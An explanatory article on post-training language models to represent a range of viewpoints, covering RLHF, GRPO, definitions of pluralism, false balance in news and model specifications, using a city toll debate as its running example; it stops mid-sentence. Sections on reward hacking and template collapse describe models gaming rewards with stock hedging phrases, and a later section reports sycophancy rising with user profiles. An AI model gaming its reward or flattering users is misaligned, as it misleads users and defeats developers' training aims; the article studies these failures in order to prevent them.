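# Rewarding viewpoint diversity in language models without formulaic both-sidesism

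## Training by reward, and the difficulty of rewarding many viewpoints

People ask large language models, which are programs that write text in reply to text, about matters on which people disagree, such as taxes, schools, punishment or the use of a street. The answers depend heavily on a stage of training in which developers score what the model writes and adjust the model to score higher. This training tends to narrow the range of views a model expresses. A developer who wants a wider range can make diversity part of the score, but a model can often raise its score with a stock reply such as "some say this, others say that", whatever the question. Both difficulties are part of pluralistic alignment, the effort to make AI systems reflect the differing values of the people they affect.

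### How a model learns from scores

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous body of text. This pretraining teaches the model to continue a passage but does little to teach it to answer people. Further training, called post-training, shapes how it answers them. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates the difference with Llama 3.1 405B, a large model made by Meta. Given the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the pretrained version supplied the right name and then continued with fragments of news and calendar entries. A post-trained version of the same size replied in two plain sentences and stopped.

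The best-known method of post-training is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes OpenAI's version, on which much later work builds. About forty contractors first wrote good answers to a set of prompts, and OpenAI trained its model GPT-3 to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked the model's own answers, four to nine at a time. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a winner and a loser.

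The team used these pairs to train a reward model, a second language model that gives an answer to a prompt a single numerical score. It was trained so that the difference between two answers' scores predicts how likely a labeller is to prefer one to the other. In the last step, the model being trained wrote answers to new prompts, the reward model scored them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely.

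Researchers call the model under training the policy, and they treat it as a probability distribution over the possible answers to a prompt. If a thousand people ask the same model, "Should our city charge drivers to enter the centre?", they will not all get the same reply, because the model picks its words partly at random. Training moves probability from some answers to others.

The scores come from particular people, who do not always agree. In the OpenAI project, any two labellers agreed about 73% of the time, and most comparisons went to only one labeller, so a disagreement could not show up. Ouyang and colleagues warned that the average preference may be the wrong target where labellers disagree, and that no system can match everyone's preferences at once. A labeller who drives to work and one who lives on a busy street might well rank the same two answers about the toll in opposite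 orders, but the reward model still has to give each answer a single number.

A policy that chases this number without restraint can end up producing nonsense: repeated text, sudden changes of language, strings of odd characters. Developers therefore charge it for moving away from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. The charge is the KL penalty, after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. For a prompt *x*, training looks for the policy π that maximises

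$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

The first term is the average score *r* of the policy's answers *y*. The second is the average logarithm of the ratio between the probability that the policy gives each of these answers and the probability that the reference model π<sub>ref</sub> gives it. This average is zero when the two distributions match and becomes large when the policy puts much of its probability on answers that the reference model would rarely produce. The number β sets the weight of this penalty, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to its starting point and leaves it less free to pursue reward. Lambert reports that most RLHF systems still used this penalty in 2026.

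The score *r* can come from sources other than a model trained on human comparisons. In mathematics, a program can often check the final answer. For questions with no answer key, such as the toll question, developers can use a judge model, a language model that grades answers according to written instructions. Lambert reprints an early judging prompt that lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth and creativity as factors to consider, and length as one to ignore. A designer interested in viewpoints could instead ask the judge whether the answer gives a fair account of what people in the city think. This flexibility makes judge models attractive for the purpose, although in tests they have tended to match known preferences less well than purpose-built reward models.

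### Scoring answers in groups

The algorithm that turns scores into changes in the policy also matters for diversity. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on training models to solve mathematics problems, introduced a widely used one called group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The older algorithm that OpenAI had used needs an additional model, about as large as the policy, to estimate what score to expect. GRPO instead has the policy write several answers to the same prompt and uses their average score as the estimate. Each answer's advantage is its score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread.

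Suppose the policy writes four answers to the toll question, and a judge model scores them out of 100 for general quality. The scores average 50, with a standard deviation of 25.

| Answer | Score | Score minus average | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backs the charge, with clear reasons | 85 | +35 | +1.4 |
| Backs the charge, with vague reasons | 55 | +5 | +0.2 |
| Opposes the charge, in a muddled way | 45 | −5 | −0.2 |
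| Wanders off into the history of the car | 15 | −35 | −1.4 |

The update makes the first answer much more probable and the last much less probable, and changes the other two slightly. The KL penalty and a limit on the size of each step both restrain the change. The exact figures depend on a convention, as *OR Else* (2026), a later paper on policy optimisation, points out. Dividing the sum of squared deviations by three instead of four, as statisticians usually do for samples, would reduce 1.4 to about 1.2.

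The answer in the third row lost probability because it was muddled. But it was also the only one of the four that opposed the charge, so training may make the model less likely to oppose the charge as well as less likely to give muddled answers.

Two other properties of the calculation matter when rewarding diversity. First, the advantages depend only on how scores compare within the group. Scores of 53.5, 50.5, 49.5 and 46.5 would give the same four advantages, so a trivial difference in measured quality can change the policy as much as a large one. Second, when the reward is a single score for the whole answer, the original form of GRPO gives every word the same advantage. If the best answer in the group opens with "This is a complex issue", training reinforces that phrase as much as the answer's most informative sentence.

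### Two answers about the toll

What should a good answer to the toll question look like? For an invented city, it might run as follows.

> The council's trial last spring cut traffic in the centre by a sixth, so the debate here has mostly moved from whether a charge would work to who should pay. Night staff at the hospital finish before the first bus runs, and many of them live across the river because rents are lower there. Some residents think it unfair to charge those drivers, even for cleaner air. Most parents at the Mill Street school think anyone who drives past the playground, rich or poor, should pay for the fumes. A third group objects to any charge for using a public street. Exempting night workers would meet the first group's objection but not the third's.

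Here is another answer to the same question.

> Charging drivers to enter the centre is a complex issue with valid points on both sides. Supporters say it would reduce congestion and raise money for public services. Critics doubt that it would work, and say it could burden people on low incomes and hurt small businesses. Ultimately, the right choice depends on the community's priorities, and decision-makers should weigh the costs and benefits carefully.

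The second answer, unlike the first, would still make sense if we replaced "drivers to enter the centre" with "shoppers for plastic bags" and "congestion" with "litter". It could then be used in a debate about plastic bag charges in any town.

Viewpoint diversity here means the range of positions that a model's answers represent, together with the reasons people have for holding them. The answer about the night staff, for example, presents three camps that accept the same trial result but disagree about fairness to the low-paid, responsibility for pollution, and free use of the street. Diversity can also exist across many answers that each argue for one position. Varied wording does not count, since a hundred differently phrased answers can all express the same opinion.

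Mode collapse is the loss of that spread: the policy concentrates on a few answers to a prompt although others are as good. If the cases for and against the toll are equally strong but the policy supports it in 99 replies out of 100, the policy has collapsed. The average score in the training objective does not prevent this, because a policy that repeats one excellent answer scores as high as one that varies among ten equally good ones. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026), a survey, lists mode collapse among the documented failures of RLHF.

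The second answer illustrates both-sidesism, which means setting out opposing positions without regard to the evidence or to what divides them. Many writers use the word slightly more narrowly. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) treats it as another name for false balance, which means presenting positions as equally supported when the evidence favours one. The second answer also does this when it sets "it would reduce congestion" against "critics doubt that it would work", although the city's trial has given fairly good evidence on the question. Removing the critics' doubt would hardly improve the answer, however. Sensible people hold all the remaining positions, but a reader would still not learn who holds them in this city or why. The same paper also counts phrases such as "critics say" and "many people believe" as a form of bias in their own right, because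 they introduce an opinion without attributing it to anyone in particular.

The habit has respectable origins. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a classification of bias in journalism, traces false balance to the wish to show both sides and let the audience decide. It also cites a criticism by the writer Sarah Stein Lubrano that staging a conflict as a debate can hide how much of it comes from clashing interests. A list of points for and against the toll, for example, leaves out this kind of conflict. A nurse from across the river and a parent on Mill Street may agree about every fact and argument and still want different things, because the nurse would pay the charge and the parent's child would breathe the cleaner air.

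### What a reward can measure

A human reader can easily see that the first answer is better, but training requires a numerical score, and that score must be based on something a program or a judge model can detect.

This difficulty predates the interest in viewpoints. Every reward in RLHF is a proxy for a goal that nobody can measure directly, such as being useful to the person who asked. When a policy scores well on the reward without doing what its designers meant to encourage, researchers call it reward hacking. Lambert mentions long, confident-sounding answers that help no more than short ones, and the repetition of rare words that happen to raise a reward model's score. Reward hacking differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. A policy that hacks its reward gets better at what the reward measures, even on new prompts, but the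 reward doesn't fully capture the goal. Lambert lists stock phrases and uninformative hedging among the signs of reward hacking in early chat models, which is already close to the second answer about the toll.

A reward for diversity has to rely on similar proxies. It might count the positions in an answer, check that they differ from one another, or compare them with a list that people drew up in advance. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (Fu, Son and Bogunovic, 2026) adds three such proxies together in a reward for GRPO. The first is coverage, the share of a reference set of perspectives that the answer contains, as measured by a model that compares the meanings of sentences. The second is the proportion of the answer's own perspectives that are distinct. The third is a small bonus for format, part of which goes to lines that open with "In the perspective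 of", followed by a name and an explanation. A regular layout makes the comparison of meanings more reliable, but the bonus also rewards the policy for using a template.

A coverage score might compare the two answers about the toll with a reference list of five entries: less congestion, money for public services, the burden on people with low incomes, harm to small businesses, and the freedom to use a public street. The stock answer matches four of them. The answer about the night staff matches three, and it gets no credit for its point about the school, which isn't on the list. If the two were in the same group under GRPO, the stock answer would score higher and training would make it more probable. The stock answer is also easier for the policy to produce, because it requires no knowledge of the hospital, the buses or the trial, and the same frame will get a similar score on other policy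 questions. If training goes far enough in this direction, it ends in template collapse, where answers may vary for any one prompt but follow the same pattern across prompts.

Banning particular phrases is unlikely to help much, because a policy penalized for "critics say" will probably switch to "opponents argue". The designer instead needs to make representing real disagreement the easiest way for a policy to score well. That means representing the positions people hold, the facts or values that separate them, and how strongly the evidence supports each position. Because a reward can depend only on measurable signs of diversity, the question is whether a designer can choose and combine signs to achieve this. The right signs depend on the kind of diversity the designer wants. Several views within one answer, a spread of views across many answers, and a faithful account of one requested view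 each require a different measurement.

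## Choosing what kind of viewpoint diversity to reward

Much of the research on pluralistic alignment starts from three definitions of what a pluralistic model would do. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024) proposed them in *Position: A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* to give separate lines of work a common basis. To see how the definitions differ, suppose a survey in the city debating the toll finds that 60% of residents support the charge and 40% oppose it. Most Mill Street parents support it. The opponents include many of the hospital's night staff, as well as the people who object to any charge for using a public street.

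### Three definitions

Overton pluralism concerns the set of reasonable answers to a question. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as correct if someone can verify it conclusively, or if the overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds would agree with it. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a significant part of the population would agree with it. Developers may add restrictions of their own, for example for safety. The Overton window, a term that political scientists use for the ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time, then becomes the set of all reasonable answers *y* to a question *x*:

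$$W(x)=\{\,y : (x,y)\in\mathcal{R}\,\}$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ contains every pairing of a question with a reasonable answer to it. A model $\mathcal{M}$ is Overton-pluralistic if $\mathcal{M}(x)=W(x)$, meaning it gives all the reasonable answers to $x$ and no others. A single response can do this by combining those answers.

Distributional pluralism requires a reference population *G*, such as the adults of the city. The model must be as likely to give each answer as that population is:

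$$P_{\mathcal{M}}(y\mid x)=P_{G}(y\mid x)$$

Steerable pluralism requires a set *A* of perspectives the model should be able to adopt, such as a culture, a school of political thought or a single value. For every perspective *a* in *A*, the response $\mathcal{M}(x,a)$ must be consistent with *a* or follow from it.

An ideal model of each kind would handle the toll question as follows.

| Target | One request | 100 requests |
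|---|---|---|
| Overton | A survey of the positions for and against, with the reasons people hold them | The same survey 100 times, perhaps in different words |
| Distributional | A case for the charge, or a case against it | About 60 cases for and 40 against |
| Steerable | For a user who asks for a night nurse's view, the nurse's case against the charge | As many cases from each perspective as users ask for |

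The distributional model would rarely produce exactly 60 cases for the charge, because each answer is a random draw. The count would typically fall within about five of 60, and seldom below 50 or above 70. The Overton model does not use the 60–40 figure. Its survey would contain the same positions if the city were split 75 to 25, as long as a quarter of the residents still counts as a significant part.

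### Variety inside an answer and variety across answers

An Overton-pluralistic model presents several viewpoints within each answer, while a distributionally pluralistic model varies its viewpoint across answers. A measure designed for one can be badly wrong for the other.

Entropy is a common measure of spread. If a model's answers fall into categories with probabilities $p_i$, their entropy is $-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$. This is zero when every answer lands in the same category, and with two categories it reaches its maximum of one bit at an even split. If we sort the answers about the toll by stance (for, against, or both), the model that matches the city has an entropy of 0.97 bits. A model that backs the charge every time has an entropy of zero. The perfect Overton model also has an entropy of zero, because all its answers fall under "both", so it would look collapsed to anyone who relied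 on entropy.

The Overton model looks even worse when compared directly with the population. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a review of the field, lists total variation distance among the common measures. This is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and it runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The distance from the city's opinion is 0.4 for the model that always backs the charge and 1 for the Overton model, because the survey recorded no resident as answering "both".

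The distributional model has the opposite weakness. If a thousand residents each ask it once, about 600 will read only a case for the charge and about 400 only a case against it. Only someone who reads many of the answers will see the full range of opinion. Sorensen and colleagues accept that one model may be unable to satisfy both definitions. Ordinary post-training may already favour Overton pluralism, since *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (Lake, Choi and Durrett, 2024) reports a shift in that direction.

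One answer can still give some information about proportions, such as that six in ten residents support the charge. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) proposes a measure for this intermediate case, based on how prominent each theme is within the range of reasonable responses and not only on whether it appears.

The kind of pluralism a designer wants determines whether the reward should score answers singly or as a group. A judge model can score a single answer for coverage, but it can't tell from one answer arguing for the charge whether the answers as a whole match a 60–40 split. Distributional pluralism therefore needs a set-level reward, which gives one score to a group of answers. A reward for steerable pluralism can score answers singly, but the judge also has to know which perspective the user requested. If a designer wanted the 60–40 split but scored each answer for coverage, GRPO would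 train the model to survey both sides in every answer instead of arguing for one side in each.

### Advice, and who decides what is reasonable

Overton pluralism has most to offer when someone simply asks whether the city should charge drivers, because that person probably wants help making up their mind. Sorensen and colleagues point out that language models often give confident but inconsistent advice, and that this advice affects what people decide. A model that supported the toll on Monday and opposed it on Tuesday would push two neighbours in different directions for no reason. An answer that covers several views gives both neighbours something to deliberate about. Civic information calls for similar treatment. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour, so that people can reach their own conclusions.

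All of this depends on someone deciding which views are reasonable. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, trace the idea to the philosopher John Rawls, who held that citizens of a free society will always have conflicting but reasonable views and deliberately left "reasonable" vague. A reward needs a more precise definition. Sorensen and colleagues suggest asking a sample of people the question, grouping similar answers, then polling people again about which groups of answers are reasonable and keeping those that reach a minimum level of support.

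A threshold of this kind favours large groups. The night staff who live across the river may be 2% of the city, and a 5% threshold would remove them from the debate even though they would pay the charge five times a week. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) warns that pluralistic methods may silence marginal views this way, because they still define which views are in bounds. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers a better criterion for such cases, defining legitimate stakeholders as groups whose welfare, rights, role or responsibilities a decision materially affects. The night staff qualify however few they are. This criterion would not settle every case, since people also disagree about who is affected, but it gives a designer a reason other than popularity to include a view.

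Developers can also ask the public about the limits. OpenAI recruited about a thousand people living in 19 countries to review model behaviour on value-sensitive topics, and compared their preferences with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The company kept the final decision, changing the document to reflect some of the differences and declining to adopt others, citing practical difficulties. The consultation was also limited to people who could read English.

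In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval*, Stray, Yang and colleagues (2026) ask people on each side whether they approve of the answer, instead of drawing up a window. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be an answer's approval among supporters and opponents of the toll. Stray and colleagues keep only the answers for which no alternative would raise one side's approval without lowering the other's, then choose the one with the smallest gap $|s_1-s_2|$. They tested this method with 7,434 US participants on 20 disputed issues. Answers written to present both sides came out best most often, and their approval was less than 10% lower than that of one-sided answers that agreed with the reader.

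This is good evidence that people who disagree about a policy can approve of the same answer, but weaker evidence about how people react to stock answers. Every balanced answer in the study had the same layout, with a short paragraph for each side and a closing sentence about trade-offs. Each participant rated only four answers, drawn at random from eight types, so few participants would have seen enough balanced ones to notice the pattern. A reward built on approval could therefore favour the kind of template a designer wants to avoid.

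A reward built on a window has a similar weakness if its entries are as generic as those on the five-item list that favoured the stock answer about the toll. Ratto, Moturu and Silver (2026), in *Socially Grounded Agentic AI*, object that lists of viewpoints leave out the social structure that produced them. They would tie each view to a role, meaning a position with its own obligations, sources of knowledge and relations to other positions. In the toll debate, the entries might be a nurse who finishes before the first bus, a parent whose child's playground borders the road, and a council treasurer who has to fund the buses. An answer would have to discuss this particular city to cover them. The proposal is still untested, and such a list would be demanding to compile, but it would replace the generic entries that cause the weakness.

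Coverage also needs to be paired with a second measure, since a model can raise it by adding views. Stray and colleagues criticise the coverage score that accompanies OvertonBench, a benchmark for Overton pluralism, because extra views always help the score, even though they lengthen the answer and may make some readers like it less. Wu and Bodhwani pair coverage with validity, the share of the answer's perspectives that belong to the reference set. If the set contains the views of the nurse, the parent and the treasurer, an answer that presents all three along with a rumour that the council plans to confiscate cars has 100% coverage and 75% validity. Wu and Bodhwani also recommend recording who proposed each view, who judged it defensible, and where the judges disagreed. Drawing a window always involves contestable choices, and this record lets other people challenge them.

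### Survey simulation, and the authority of present opinion

Distributional pluralism suits a different user, such as a council officer who tries out a questionnaire on a language model before paying for a real survey. The officer needs individual answers from simulated residents rather than a hundred overviews of the debate, and those answers should normally divide roughly as the city's real residents do. Otherwise, a 90 to 10 split on a draft question would give the officer no reason to suspect its wording.

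Close splits are common in surveys. According to *Demographic Pluralism* (2026), no answer had more than 60% support in 56.8% of the question-and-country pairs in GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of international survey questions. A model that always gave the most popular answer would misrepresent at least four in ten respondents in each of these pairs.

A model can match the overall split without representing anyone accurately. Suppose two districts have equal populations, with 80% support for the toll in the centre and 40% across the river. A model that reversed the two figures when asked about each district would still match the city's overall 60%. Wu and Bodhwani construct a case like this to show why developers should check subgroups as well as totals. They also describe a group that splits 70%, 20% and 10% among three answers, and a model that predicts 70%, 30% and 0%. The total variation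 distance is only 0.1, even though the model leaves out an answer that one person in ten gives.

The deeper objection is that a view's current popularity is not a good reason for a model to express it more often. Sorensen and colleagues acknowledge that a model matched to public opinion would express common views often even when they are harmful, and that it is unclear whose opinions a general chatbot should match. Ratto and colleagues add that existing inequalities shape the distribution of opinion, and that it shifts over time. In the city, the trial may well have raised support for the charge, but a model trained on an older survey would still reproduce the earlier doubts. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) proposes a feedback loop in which models learn from people's opinions and influence them in turn, which could entrench the opinions of whole groups.

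These objections are strong when people ask for advice or information, and much weaker when they ask what a population thinks. Wu and Bodhwani separate learning what people believe from deciding how a system should act on it. The council officer is asking what people believe, so the 60–40 split is the right answer, but it doesn't determine what the model should tell an undecided resident. Even for descriptive uses, Ratto and colleagues would have the system disclose which population and data its answer represents, and perhaps let users choose another population. The officer could then see that the figures predate the trial.

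### Drafting an argument, and the risk of flattery

A councillor who opposes the toll asks for a speech against it. A survey of the debate would not meet the request, and neither would a speech in favour, even if the model wrote speeches against the toll 40% of the time. The councillor needs steerable pluralism. Sorensen and colleagues argue more broadly that if developers align a model so firmly to one outlook that it can't take up another, it is of little use to people who don't share that outlook.

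To reward steering, a designer has to distinguish a faithful answer from one that has merely changed. Wu and Bodhwani suggest measuring how far a request brings the model towards evidence about the group in question:

$$\Delta_g = D(P_0,P_H^g)-D(P_{s=g},P_H^g)$$

*D* is a distance between distributions, $P_0$ is the model's behaviour without the request, $P_{s=g}$ is its behaviour when asked to answer as group *g*, and $P_H^g$ is the group's recorded opinion. Suppose 40% of residents across the river support the toll, and the model supports it 60% of the time by default. Asked to answer as one of these residents, the model supports it 5% of the time. The change is in the right direction, but the total variation distance has grown from 0.2 to 0.35, so $\Delta_g$ is −0.15. The model now presents a divided group as almost unanimously opposed. For a perspective such as "someone who puts clean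 air first", survey shares are of no use, so the judge has to assess whether the argument follows from that value.

Critics worry that steering will mostly give people views they already hold, a danger Ziems and colleagues describe as a personalised echo chamber. There is some evidence for this. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) reports that giving models a stored profile of the user was associated with more agreement with that user, although context did not have this effect in GPT 5.1. In *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) used three methods to adapt four models to the opinions of 13 demographic groups, then tested them on prompts that contained no sign of the user's identity. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, rose or fell depending on the group and the measure. A model could become less accommodating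 in style and more compliant in substance. Steering therefore does not seem to increase sycophancy uniformly, but a single sycophancy score could hide real changes.

Much of the danger comes from steering that nobody requested. The councillor knows that the speech is one-sided, and an opponent preparing for the debate might ask for the same speech. But if a chatbot infers from old conversations that a resident dislikes taxes, and therefore stresses the toll's cost, she doesn't know that its answer is one-sided. A designer can reward one-sided answers only when the user's prompt names the perspective. For systems that personalise, *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) recommends explicit diversity constraints. In political conversation, this could mean acknowledging the resident's dislike of taxes and then introducing the parents'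 case. Designers still need some limits on the permitted perspectives, for example to exclude hate speech, and setting those limits raises the same dispute as drawing the window.

### Scoring several aims together

A general assistant will receive all these requests about the same toll. Fisher and colleagues suggest using a fixed decision tree of questions about the query to choose a response strategy, an approach that is transparent but rigid. A designer could sort training prompts in a similar way and give each type its own reward. The model would then have several scores, and averaging them could hide a decline in one.

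Sorensen and colleagues define three classes of benchmark for this situation. A multi-objective benchmark reports each objective separately. One model is a Pareto improvement on another only if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. If a new version covers more views about the toll but gets the trial's results wrong more often, the benchmark shows both changes and ranks neither version above the other. A developer who needs a ranking must openly choose a function that combines the objectives.

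A trade-off steerable benchmark tests whether one model can adjust to different ways of combining objectives. Let $\mathcal{F}$ be a set of functions that each combine the objectives into one score, perhaps one that favours brevity and another that favours completeness. The benchmark scores the model under each function $f$ when it is steered towards that function, written $\mathcal{M}_f$, and adds up the scores, $\sum_{f\in\mathcal{F}} f(\mathcal{M}_f)$. A model that always writes the same medium-length survey would score poorly under both functions.

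In a jury-pluralistic benchmark the separate scores come from people. Each of *n* jurors gives an answer a rating $j_i$, and a welfare function combines the ratings. One family of functions has a parameter α that sets how much inequality between jurors matters:

$$w_\alpha=\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} j_i^{\,1-\alpha}\Big)^{\frac{1}{1-\alpha}}$$

At α = 0 the formula gives the ordinary average. As α grows, low ratings count for more, until only the least satisfied juror matters. At α = 1 the formula is undefined, and the geometric mean replaces it. Suppose ten jurors reflect the city's split, with six supporting the toll and four opposing it. A one-sided case for the toll gets 0.9 from each supporter and 0.2 from each opponent, and a survey of the debate gets 0.6 from everyone. The one-sided case has the higher average, 0.62 against 0.60. At α = 1 it falls to 0.49 while the survey stays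 at 0.60, and if only the lowest rating counts, it falls to 0.2 and the survey still scores 0.60.

The calculation assumes that one juror's 0.6 means the same as another's, which is doubtful, and a jury model needs a lot of data about each person or group. But this approach makes explicit a choice that is usually hidden in ordinary RLHF. A reward model trained on the pooled preferences of these ten people could well favour the one-sided case without anyone deciding that the majority's satisfaction should outweigh the minority's.

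## Deciding which questions call for several views, and how much weight each gets

Before rewarding an answer for its range of views, a designer has to decide whether the question calls for more than one. The jury calculation suits the toll because the ten jurors want different things. It would go wrong on "Do vaccines cause autism?" Vaccines don't, but suppose four of the ten jurors believe they do. A flat "no" would please six jurors and annoy four, while a survey of both opinions might leave everyone moderately satisfied. A welfare function that favours the least satisfied juror would then score the survey higher, even though it would mislead all ten.

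### Five kinds of question

| Kind of question | Example | What a good answer contains |
|---|---|---|
| Settled factual | Do vaccines cause autism? | The answer and the evidence for it |
| Open empirical | Will the toll hurt shops in the centre? | The credible estimates, how well the evidence supports each, and what would narrow them |
| Value | Is it fair to charge night staff who have no bus? | The best reasons for each position, normally without a verdict |
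| Mixed | Should our city charge drivers to enter the centre? | Established facts stated as facts, and several views on the rest |
| Request for one side | Write a speech against the toll | A faithful case for that side, without false claims |

A good reply to "Do vaccines cause autism?" starts with "no" and explains that researchers in several countries have compared large numbers of vaccinated and unvaccinated children without finding a link. It might add that signs of autism often become noticeable at about the age when children receive vaccines, which helps explain why some parents suspect a connection. This helps the reader understand the mistaken view without presenting it as one side of a debate.

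Part of the toll question is settled too, since the trial cut traffic by a sixth. Whether shops would lose trade is still uncertain, and each estimate should be weighted by the evidence for it. Evidence can't settle whether the nurse's claim to an exemption outweighs the parent's claim to clean air, so the weight each claim gets has to depend on considerations such as who is affected and how seriously.

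A single topic can raise both settled and disputed questions. "Should schools require the measles vaccine?" is a mixed question because it involves both. A good answer treats the safety evidence as settled and presents several views on how far the state may limit parents' choices. Labelling the whole topic "settled" would suppress the disagreement over parents' choices, while labelling it "controversial" would invite false balance about safety.

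Requests to argue one side also need a limit. The councillor's speech can leave out the children on Mill Street, but it can't claim that traffic rose during the trial. An essay arguing that vaccines cause autism is a harder case, because its central claim is false. A model could reasonably present the argument as believers make it, if it attributes the argument to them and points out the error.

### False balance in the news

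Journalists faced the problem of false balance long before AI developers did. Northwestern University (2022) cites coverage of climate change and COVID-19 as examples, and the best-known evidence comes from climate reporting. In *Balance as Bias*, Boykoff and Boykoff (2004) examined 636 articles on global warming that four leading US newspapers published between 1988 and 2002. Just over half gave roughly equal attention to the view that people were contributing to the warming and the view that natural fluctuations alone could explain it.

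Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, cites studies that put expert agreement on human-caused warming at about 97%. An article that quotes one scientist from each side therefore gives half of its expert quotes to 3% of the experts, about seventeen times their share. The public, however, tended to think that climate scientists disagreed widely. Cook (2016), in *Closing the "consensus gap" by communicating the scientific consensus on climate change*, calls this difference between expert and public opinion the "consensus gap".

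Counting articles can't show that newspapers caused the gap, and the early experiments Koehler reviews had mixed results. Dixon, Clarke and their colleagues gave people news articles on vaccines and autism, some with only the dominant expert view and others with added claims that a link exists. Readers of the balanced articles perceived more disagreement and less certainty among the experts. But Corbett and Durfee found no reliable effect from adding a dissenting scientist's comment to an article. Jensen and Hurley found that conflicting articles raised uncertainty about one issue and lowered it about another.

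### Telling readers where the evidence lies

Reporters can't always leave out a dissenting view, especially one that many of their readers hold. The communication scholar Sharon Dunwoody recommended weight-of-evidence reporting, in which a journalist presents the competing views and tells readers which one most of the evidence and most experts support. The BBC and the US broadcaster NPR have adopted similar guidance. The approach relies on readers using that information to judge the conflicting views.

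Koehler tested that assumption under favourable conditions. In three online experiments, Americans estimated the overall review scores of ten unnamed films, out of 100. Critics had largely praised five and were divided over the other five. Every participant saw a table with the number of positive, mixed and negative reviews. Some also read an excerpt from the most positive review and one from the most negative, and Koehler told them how he had chosen them.

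The excerpts contained almost no information beyond what was in the table, but in all three experiments they made participants distinguish less sharply between the praised films and the divisive ones. The effect was modest, at 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations. It was largest when participants had to rate each excerpt, and so had to read it. In that version, people who read the excerpts gave the praised films an average estimate of 84, while those who saw only the table gave them 89. Both groups gave the divisive films about 54.

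Koehler then repeated the test with economics. Each of 402 participants saw one of four statements and the percentages of an expert panel who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. About 90% of the panel agreed on two of the statements, and opinion on the other two was divided. When participants also read one comment from each side, they perceived less agreement among the experts. On the high-consensus issues, they were also less likely to think that experts agreed enough to guide government policy. According to Pacific Standard's *Consensus Is No Match for False Balance*, people who read the comments were about a third less likely to see a consensus.

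In a more encouraging climate experiment, participants who read a statement emphasising the experts' consensus gave less weight to climate change deniers, according to Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting*. This is compatible with Koehler's findings. A clear statement of consensus seems to help readers who will meet the dissenting view anyway, but even exact figures don't fully undo the effect of setting one expert against another.

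Koehler suggests several reasons for the effect but did not test them. Two opposed comments may lead readers to picture two camps of similar size, and readers may give too much weight to an opinion even when they know someone picked it for being extreme. Both could easily happen with a chatbot's answer that has one paragraph for supporters and one for critics. On a settled question, the model should therefore avoid the layout of a debate rather than use it and add a sentence about consensus at the end.

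For open questions, it probably also matters which experts an answer quotes. In two of the film experiments, a third group read excerpts from two typical reviews instead of the most extreme ones. This group's ability to tell the films apart fell between that of the other two groups and did not differ significantly from either. That is only weak support for quoting typical experts, but there is little reason for an answer about the toll and the shops to feature the two most extreme forecasts.

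### Written standards for models

Developers have started to put such distinctions into their instructions for models. Under OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the model should base its answers to factual questions on evidence and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally describe the relevant laws, norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. OpenAI makes an exception for fundamental human rights, so the model should state clearly that slavery and genocide are wrong. It should also argue one side on request, for example that cities should limit buildings to three storeys.

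When an answer presents several views, OpenAI wants the model to divide its attention among them according to their "level of acceptance and evidential support". These two standards can conflict. If 40% of a town believed that vaccines cause autism, the belief would deserve a lot of space by the first standard and almost none by the second. Evidence should decide the weights for factual claims, and acceptance is relevant mainly to disputes over values.

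OpenAI also warns against false neutrality. If a user asks whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, the model should simply say yes. OpenAI's example of a bad reply begins "This is a complex question with many differing perspectives". Yet one of its approved answers about affirmative action calls it "a complex topic", gives one sentence to proponents and one to critics, and then asks for the user's opinion. Affirmative action does call for several views, but this answer follows the same template as the stock answer about the toll, so a judge model that relied on it as an example would reward the template.

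OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values in October 2026, as announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz compared the two versions and found them similar in philosophy and practice. He objected that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. The older version's question about tall people has the same weakness.

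Anthropic makes a similar distinction in its constitution for Claude (2026), which describes how its models should behave. It asks Claude to offer balanced information where informed people disagree because of their values or because the evidence is ambiguous, and to speak plainly where the evidence is clear.

To use such principles in a reward, a designer needs a procedure that a judge model can follow. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, developed one for the evaluation group Forum AI by interviewing senior practitioners in fields such as journalism, intelligence and policy. The judge first classifies the prompt and then applies a standard for that type:

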